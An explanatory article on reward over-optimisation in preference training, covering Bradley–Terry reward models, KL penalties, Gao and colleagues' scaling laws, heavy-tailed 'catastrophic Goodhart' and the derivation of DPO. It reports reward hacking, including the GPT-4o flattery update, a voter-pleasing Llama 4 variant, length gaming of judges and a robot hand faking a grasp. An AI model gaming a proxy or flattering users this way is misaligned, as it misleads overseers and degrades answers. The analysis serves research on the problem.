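# Over-optimisation of learned preference proxies, and whether methods without a reward model avoid reward hacking

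## Preference data, reward models and proxy objectives

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people favour. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and usually also supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons between answers and train the model on a numerical proxy built from them. The proxy is imperfect, and training hard enough on it can make the answers worse while their scores keep improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted.

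### What one label records

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the reaction normal, suggests a single practice run and advises the user to choose one or two points for the audience to remember. If an annotator reads both and chooses the second, the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply form one preference pair.

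The click records only which reply the annotator preferred. The warmer reply is also about twice as long and contains better advice, so we can't tell from this pair whether the annotator liked the sympathy, the advice or the extra words. The click also doesn't record how strong the preference was. Some annotation forms include a rating for that. An early interface at Anthropic offered an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced the results to a binary choice before training on them. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer was only preferred to the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

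Labellers also disagree with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two labellers who compared the same pair of summaries agreed about 71% of the time. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with a labeller about 70% of the time, so it matched one person's choice about as well as a second person did. The length of the summaries alone predicted the label in 57% of cases. The reward model's result is an average over fairly ordinary summaries, so it gives little assurance about how well the model judges the odd answers that heavy optimisation later produces.

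### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from clicks to scores, one has to assume something about how scores produce clicks. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward and the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The chance is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and more than 99% when it is 5. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. The amount added can also differ between prompts, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

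The model represents disagreement as noise around a single shared score. A split of 73 to 27 over the panicking user could equally come from annotators who all waver a little or from two groups with settled tastes, a larger one that wants comfort and a smaller one that wants to be told to get on with it. One number per answer cannot distinguish these cases. It also cannot represent intransitive preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert lists these among the ways practice departs from the theory, but he still regards the formula as a useful approximation that often works.

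### Training in two stages

For any prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. The model in training, viewed as this distribution, is called the policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the standard two-stage method to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 proposed fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it.

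*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes one way of collecting preference data, in which the supervised fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer. The pairs therefore consist of the kind of answers this model already tends to write.

Next, developers build the reward model. They typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the observed label:

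loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores the chosen answer 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Each update raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, with the largest effect from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. According to Lambert, it is most common to train for a single pass through the data, because more passes can lead to overfitting.

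In the second stage the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm moves probability towards the answers with high scores. The objective has two terms:

average reward − beta × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The penalty then lowers the reward by 2.3 times beta for an answer that has become ten times more likely than it was under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

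This objective has an exact solution, and much of the later theory rests on it. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average over the policy's answers of

reward − beta × log(policy probability / reference probability)

Dividing by −beta turns this into a minimisation of the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) − reward/beta. Apart from a constant, that is the KL divergence between the policy and a second distribution, which takes each reference probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/beta) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore that second distribution:

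optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward/beta) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers to the prompt.

If the two replies to the panicking user are the only ones possible, the reference policy gives the brisk one 80% of the time, and the warm one's reward is 1 higher, then the optimal policy gives the warm reply 40% of the time with beta at 1, 65% with beta at 0.5, and 99.98% with beta at 0.1. This reward gap comes from annotators who preferred the warm reply 73% to 27%, so with a small beta the policy gives that reply far more consistently than the annotators preferred it.

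The exponential magnifies errors just as much. For example, the reference policy might write a bizarre answer once in a million times, and that answer might deserve the same score as every other. If the reward model overrates it by 1.4 and beta is still 0.1, its weight rises by a factor of exp(14), about 1.2 million, and the optimal policy writes it more than half the time. The error would barely affect a test of the reward model's accuracy, because the answer almost never occurs.

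In practice, nobody computes the optimum this way, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum gradually, using successive batches of sampled answers, and how close it gets depends on how long training lasts.

### True objective, proxy objective and gold reward

The two-stage method optimises a proxy objective, the reward model's score. The true objective is what people would prefer on full consideration, which no one observes directly. The two can differ because the reward model fails to reproduce the labels, or because the labels fail to reflect what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate the second problem with an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people labelling its behaviour mistook this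 for a real grasp. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject.

Measuring even the first gap with people would take a great many labels, and Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract for preference data costs around $500,000. Gao and colleagues instead used a large fixed reward model in place of human annotators. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score, which they call the gold reward. Over-optimisation shows up as a gold reward that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this method measures only the first gap. If every annotator favours long answers regardless of quality, the gold model learns the same bias, and the experiment treats length as a sign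 of quality.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general hazard that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, but developers can't detect it in the same way. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does worse on held-out data from the same task, and the proxy score is enough to show this. In over-optimisation, the policy's reward model score keeps rising, even on new prompts, while the true objective falls. Testing on new prompts therefore doesn't reveal the problem if the same reward model does the scoring. The resulting answers can be long and confident without being more helpful, or they can be nonsense, such as a rare word repeated over and over because of a quirk in the reward model.

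Lambert's claim that over-optimisation is a measurement problem and "isn't a generalization problem" is true of the policy but not entirely of the reward model. Overfitting the reward model to its training pairs can contribute to over-optimisation, because it is one source of the errors that the policy later exploits. Gao and colleagues go further and treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

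In a 2022 experiment at Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's. A second reward model can therefore expose errors specific to the first, but not errors present in both halves of the data.

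OpenAI encountered shared errors of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and validate almost anything they wrote. The company released the update on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the training had included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal overpowered the others. Some expert testers said the model felt off, but no evaluation at the time tracked flattery. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and people preferred it in live comparisons, so fresh human preferences agreed with the proxy even though the update was worse by the true objective.

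### Win rates and model judges

Since the true objective cannot be measured directly, researchers usually compare models by win rate. Two models answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer to each, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the first model wins. A win rate of 50% means the models are evenly matched. The result depends as much on the opponent as on the judge, so a 70% win rate against a weak reference policy is a much weaker result than 70% against a strong commercial model.

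Human judges are slow and expensive, so the judge is often another language model, as in the widely used chat benchmark AlpacaEval. The model judge is another proxy that developers can over-optimise. Lambert reports that preference training reliably raises scores from model judges without a proportional gain in real use. He cites a model with 7 billion parameters that appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval in April 2024 but did not beat it in actual use. Answer length was gamed so much that the benchmark's maintainers added a statistical correction for it.

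Human judges can be exploited too. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous answers, Meta took second place in April 2025 with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned to please voters and gave enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta had released ranked far lower when it was added.

A judge may share the tastes of the people who labelled the training data. If so, a rising win rate can mean that the answers are better, or only that they suit those tastes more closely. A falling win rate is stronger evidence that the answers have got worse, because such a judge would be biased in the policy's favour.

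In the two-stage method, the reward model is a separate network, and optimisation finds the answers that this network overrates. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which omits the reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs, with a loss derived from the closed-form optimum above. This raises the question of whether omitting the reward model also prevents reward hacking. When DPO was new, Lambert wondered in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a 2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, whether optimising a proxy more directly might cause performance problems of its own.

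## Why quality rises and then falls against a reward model

Training against a reward model usually makes answers better before it makes them worse. Researchers had seen this often, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully, in 2022 experiments with models from the GPT-3 generation. Later work still builds on the curves they found.

### The experiment and its two laws

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. In each of the 100,000 pairs, the chosen answer was the one with the higher gold score, so the labels contained none of the disagreement found among human annotators. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

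They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The policy's parameters stay the same, but the whole procedure amounts to a new policy, whose KL divergence from the original depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The other way was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of these runs had no KL penalty, so training could move the policy far from its starting point without penalty.

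One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which is correct. With n at 100, it selected a description of a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With n at 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model wrongly scored higher than the sponge.

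Single prompts are erratic like this, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues describe it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward, R, is

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward climbs and b sets how soon it starts to fall. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold very close to that point.

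With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n is d − 0.2d². Its slope is 1 − 0.4d, so the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, but 16 answers would give 79% of the peak gain. At 60,000 answers, or 10 nats, the gain is only 7% below the peak. It falls to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers per prompt, which is too many to sample in practice.

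Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, because each update builds on the previous one. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The second formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak.

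At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved the policy less than best-of-n did, and also over-optimised it less. Comparing the methods at equal proxy scores removes much of this difference, although reinforcement learning then reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they ran a weaker check by fitting the formula to the early part of each run and comparing it with the rest.

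### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Over-optimisation was milder with larger proxies. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of a fit every proxy size, while b fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. A smaller b makes the peak higher and places it at a greater distance. In the best-of-n example above, halving b to 0.1 would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there.

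More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same pairs gave the same gold score as one, while a single pass over four times as many pairs gave a much higher score. Proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but Gao and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

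Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation when policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters were compared. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

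### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, the attainable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

They derive this from a simplified model in which the policy picks an answer from a large pool. The true reward of each answer is an independent draw from the same Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. The policy learns about the rewards only through the M comparisons, and its average gain can't exceed

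σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K in this bound is the limit, in nats, on how far the policy may move from one that chooses without regard to reward. This limits how much the policy can favour good answers, and with Gaussian rewards its gain is at most σ√(2K).

The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the rest of the pool, so the policy can do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of many Gaussian draws rises only slowly above the mean as the number of draws grows, which produces the logarithm.

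The data-limited ceiling grows slowly with more data. If every answer in the pool is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the ceiling is σ√(2 × log 20,001), or 4.45σ, with 10,000 comparisons and 5.39σ with 1,000,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by 21%. The percentage increase is larger when fewer answers are relevant. With p at 0.01, the same extra data raises the ceiling by 37%, from a lower starting point.

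Aouad and colleagues use the bound to recommend setting the budget K near log(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some of the gain the data could support, and a larger one gives the policy room to over-optimise. However, the bound only limits how much a policy could gain, so it doesn't show whether or how far quality falls once the policy exceeds the recommended budget.

Their experiment repeats the earlier design with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Each proxy learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached.

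For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a fit in √M and 57.1% for a fit in M. For the two larger proxies, the √log M fit accounted for 98.9% and 97.2%. Reweighting the sampled answers exponentially by proxy score, as in the formula for the optimal policy, gave nearly the same results. The fit was slightly worse, at 94.7% to 96.3%, when the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them.

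These fits are strong evidence that the gain grows slowly with data, but only weak evidence that it follows a square root. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fit almost as well as the square root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M. However, the noiseless results for the larger proxies favour the square root.

The experiment also stopped at 8 nats, which is less than log(pM) for the largest dataset unless p is below about 1%. It therefore tests the growth with M more than the advice about K. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the gold scores were not exactly Gaussian and that they have not yet tested the law with human preferences or actual policy training.

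### Why random noise alone doesn't cause a fall

The simplest account of an imperfect proxy is that its score equals the true reward plus random noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, independent of the true reward, and has the same variance. If we select answers that the proxy scores 4 points above average, then on average 2 of those points are real and the other 2 are luck. The general formula is

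expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

The same shortfall occurs in any selection on a noisy measure, such as hiring the candidate with the best interview. The true reward rises only half as much as the proxy score. If the noise had nine times the variance, the true reward would rise only a tenth as much as the proxy score, but it would still rise.

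The gold reward fell in the experiments, so there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to ordinary noise. They expect most of the decline, which b describes, to come from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. This is their interpretation of the fitted curves, which they did not test separately.

### Errors on unfamiliar answers

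A reward model learns from answers generated by an earlier policy, so it has to extrapolate as training moves the policy away from those answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which longer answers are always better. A reward model trained on it may learn to favour length without limit, even though length stops helping at some point beyond the data. The labels in this example are correct, unlike those from annotators who themselves favour length or flattery.

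A small calculation shows how such errors make quality rise and then fall. Suppose the reward model scores ordinary answers at their true quality, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One answer in 10,000 is junk with a true quality of −3, but the reward model scores it 6. Best-of-n sampling will almost certainly pick the junk whenever it appears.

| Answers sampled | Chance that junk wins | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
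|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.54 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.50 | 2.65 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.21 | −0.48 |

When the proxy is used to select the best of up to 100 answers, it looks almost perfect. With 10,000 answers, the selected answer is on average worse than a single unselected one, even though its proxy score is at its highest. About one random pair in 5,000 contains a junk answer, so a training set of 90,000 pairs would include about 18 such pairs, which may be too few to correct the proxy's error.

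Optimisation lowers quality below its starting level only if the answers the reward model overrates are worse than average. If they were as good as the average answer, heavy optimisation would just undo the earlier gains.

Accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how useful a judge is in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with them reached a lower peak rating from a gold judge. In one run the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, on a scale like chess ratings. These runs used the DPO loss, so quality can also rise and then fall when a direct preference method replaces reinforcement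 learning.

If quality falls because the policy's answers become unfamiliar to the reward model, fresh labels on its latest answers should help. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit by assuming that each new reward model follows the same reinforcement learning curve and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds gives k gains of (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)). Their sum is the original gain plus b × d × log k. Each added round increases the gain by less, and the formula must fail at some point because it implies unlimited improvement from ever shorter rounds. Losses from ordinary noise remain regardless of the number of rounds.

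### What the KL penalty does

The usual defence in the two-stage method is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied its strength using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score for a given KL divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping".

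Stopping early is useful if the developer knows where quality peaks, but nobody knows this without a gold reward. Gao and colleagues also caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO already restricts how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, and they could not explain why this restriction seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

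Part of the difficulty is that KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, regardless of the effect on quality. An assistant that starts every answer with the same unusual greeting may diverge by several nats without becoming more or less helpful. If it reverses its advice on one rare medical question, the average KL divergence may barely change. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards regions where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect on the objective, on the grounds that rewards are more accurate there. The method outperformed a KL penalty in several language-model experiments.

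### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail more completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Stock market returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. Gaussian distributions are light-tailed, so values many standard deviations from the mean almost never occur.

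*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small.

The policy in the proof copies the reference policy almost all the time and occasionally gives an answer with an enormous proxy score. Suppose the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t². A new policy whose answers score above 1,000 in 1% of cases would raise the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.08 nats. A policy whose answers score above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 cases would raise the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability exp(−t), each of these policies would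 have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

The same failure appears in the formula for the optimal policy, where Z is the average of exp(reward/beta) under the reference policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every value of beta, so no optimal policy exists, however strong the penalty. A model with a length limit has only finitely many possible answers, so Z is finite, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the reward may still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

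A policy with a KL divergence near zero behaves almost exactly like the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average therefore can't have changed much, so the huge proxy score comes with almost no real gain. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, which is a little strong for what the theorem covers, since answers end up about as good on average as they were before training. Gao and colleagues measured gold reward falling from a peak, which can happen without heavy tails.

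Training won't necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed beta, the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which allows real improvement. They see more danger when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target, because the policy can then earn more reward by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

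*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large proportional increases in an answer's probability. In one common version, both of the exploiting policies above have a Rényi divergence of about 4.6 nats, so moving further into the tail no longer lowers the exploit's divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

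Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores were mostly close to Gaussian, although the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for sequences that this model overrates found one scoring 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for so large a divergence. A stronger search might find more effective exploits, and the test covered only two models.

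According to another theorem in the paper, light-tailed errors are harmless under a KL penalty if they are also independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true reward then grows without limit as beta approaches zero. So if the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were light-tailed too, their errors must not have been independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider this the likely explanation, since answers that a reward model greatly overrates may tend to be bad.

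When the size of a proxy's errors depends on quality, stricter selection can make the result worse even if the errors average zero at every level of quality and none are heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores answers perfectly except for those within one standard deviation of the mean, where it makes Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Answers with a proxy score above 1 have an average true quality of 0.74. The average falls to 0.57 for scores above 2 and 0.32 for scores above 4. Excellent answers are so rare that most of the very high scores belong to middling answers with large positive errors.

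### Whether a proxy can be safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises its expected value can lower the true reward. Such a proxy can be cruder than the true reward if the set of possible policies is restricted. For example, suppose a robot cleans three equally valuable rooms but earns proxy reward only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must follow a fixed plan, this proxy is unhackable. If it can act at random, the proxy is hackable. Always cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy's probabilities can all vary freely, even within a small range, the only unhackable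 proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. For a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, subject to a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it disagrees even slightly with the true reward about two policies that training would never visit, or if a policy is better than the proxy suggests. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to language models, which have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so can't vary every probability independently. Skalse and colleagues give only a partial account of such restricted sets of policies. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since whether the true reward falls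 depends on which policies training reaches.

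## How direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model

DPO and the two-stage method have the same target, the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found a more direct way to train it, using the fact that each reward has exactly one optimal policy for a given reference policy and beta. A policy can therefore represent the reward for which it is optimal, so DPO trains a single network directly on the preference pairs.

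### The derivation

The starting point is the closed-form optimum for one prompt:

optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward/beta) / Z

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(optimal probability) = log(reference probability) + reward/beta − log Z

and solving for the reward gives

reward = beta × log(optimal probability / reference probability) + beta × log Z

Nobody can compute Z, but the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z depends on the prompt alone, so the term beta × log Z is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction. The difference in rewards is then

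beta × log(optimal / reference) for the chosen answer − beta × log(optimal / reference) for the rejected answer

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of the label in terms of two policies, with no reward left in it. Nobody knows the optimal policy, so DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If m is the margin between the two answers,

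m = beta × log(policy / reference) for the chosen answer − beta × log(policy / reference) for the rejected answer

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−m)))

Direct preference optimisation uses the same loss that trains a reward model in the two-stage method, except that an implicit reward, beta × log(policy / reference), replaces the reward model's score.

The two replies to the panicking user provide a check. The reference policy gave the brisk reply 80% of the time and the warm one 20%. If their rewards are 0 and 1 and beta is 1, the optimal policy gives the warm reply 40.5% of the time. The warm reply's implicit reward is then log(0.405/0.2), or 0.70, and the brisk reply's is log(0.595/0.8), or −0.30. Both are lower than the original rewards by log Z, which is 0.30, so the gap between them is still 1.

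A shift of this kind changes neither the predicted labels nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent in the implicit form, so the substitution doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn. The substitution does require the KL penalty, which, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, makes it possible to represent a reward by its optimal policy. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, and its probabilities wouldn't show how the other answers compare.

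### How one pair changes the policy

Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the model gives each label a probability of 50%. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer in one pair and halves that of the rejected answer, with beta at 0.1. The chosen answer's implicit reward becomes 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07, and the rejected answer's becomes −0.07. The margin is 0.14, so the model now gives the label a probability of about 53%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

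So a fourfold change in the ratio of the two probabilities barely moves the implied preference. To reproduce the 73% preference for the warm reply, the margin has to reach 1, which means the ratio has to grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Small changes to each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce this growth, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers have 200 tokens, raising the probability of each token in the chosen answer by 2.5% and lowering that of each token in the rejected answer by 2.5% is enough.

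Each gradient update raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to beta and to the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong order. That probability is 0.5 at the start of training. It is 0.73 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a reward margin of 1, and 0.05 for a pair that it ranks correctly by a margin of 3, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

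The margin depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Halving the chosen answer's probability and cutting the rejected answer's to an eighth of its value also gives a margin of 0.14. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family

The logarithmic loss isn't the only option. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, describe a whole family of losses, each of which is the average over preference pairs of

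g(m)

Here g is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as m grows. DPO uses the logarithmic loss. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared distance between the margin and a target of 1/2. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. The original SLiC had no reference policy. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, a later refinement divided the policy's probabilities by the reference policy's, which made SLiC a hinge-loss variant of DPO.

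The choice of g determines how strongly the policy responds to a majority among annotators. The table gives the margin with the lowest loss when many annotators label the same pair.

| Method | g(m) | 73% choose the same answer | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 1.0 | 2.2 | no finite value |
| IPO | (m − 1/2)² | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

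In DPO, the margin estimates a difference between two Bradley–Terry rewards. In IPO, it estimates how far the majority's share exceeds one half, and in SLiC it shows only which answer the majority chose. *Cal-DPO* (2024) describes not requiring the Bradley–Terry model as a potential advantage of IPO and SLiC.

Beta also has a slightly different role in DPO than in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as entering DPO implicitly, through the reference policy. With a larger beta, a smaller change in probability produces the same margin, so the policy can fit the labels while staying closer to the reference policy. But the loss only uses probabilities of answers in the dataset, while the KL divergence is an average over answers the policy would write. A policy could fit every pair with only small changes in probability and still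 move far from the reference policy on answers outside the dataset. Tang and colleagues find that the regularisation from these losses differs subtly from the KL penalty intended in the two-stage method.

### What "reward-free" means

Calling DPO "reward-free" is accurate if it means that no separate network scores answers. The policy also writes no answers during training, so training does not search for answers that a fixed scorer overrates. Reinforcement learning uses several language models and repeated sampling, and often an estimate of how well the policy does on each prompt, which makes the updates less noisy. DPO needs only the policy, the reference policy and a fixed set of preference pairs.

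Removing the reward model also limits which prompts can be used for training. PPO can train on prompts that nobody has labelled because a reward model can rate the answers, but DPO as originally proposed cannot. DPO's preference pairs may also come from a model other than the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues recommend pairs written by the reference policy, but for dialogue they used a public dataset whose answers came from an unknown model. They approximated the missing reference policy by fine-tuning another model on the chosen answers.

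DPO uses the same preference labels and the same Bradley–Terry assumption as the two-stage method. It also still has a reward, which is implicit in the policy. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) calls the policy that DPO produces "simply a byproduct" of training a reward model on the preference data. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(implicit reward/beta) gives back the policy's own probabilities, which sum to 1, so the normalising constant Z equals 1 for any policy. At every step of training, the policy is therefore exactly the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward, even when that reward is badly wrong.

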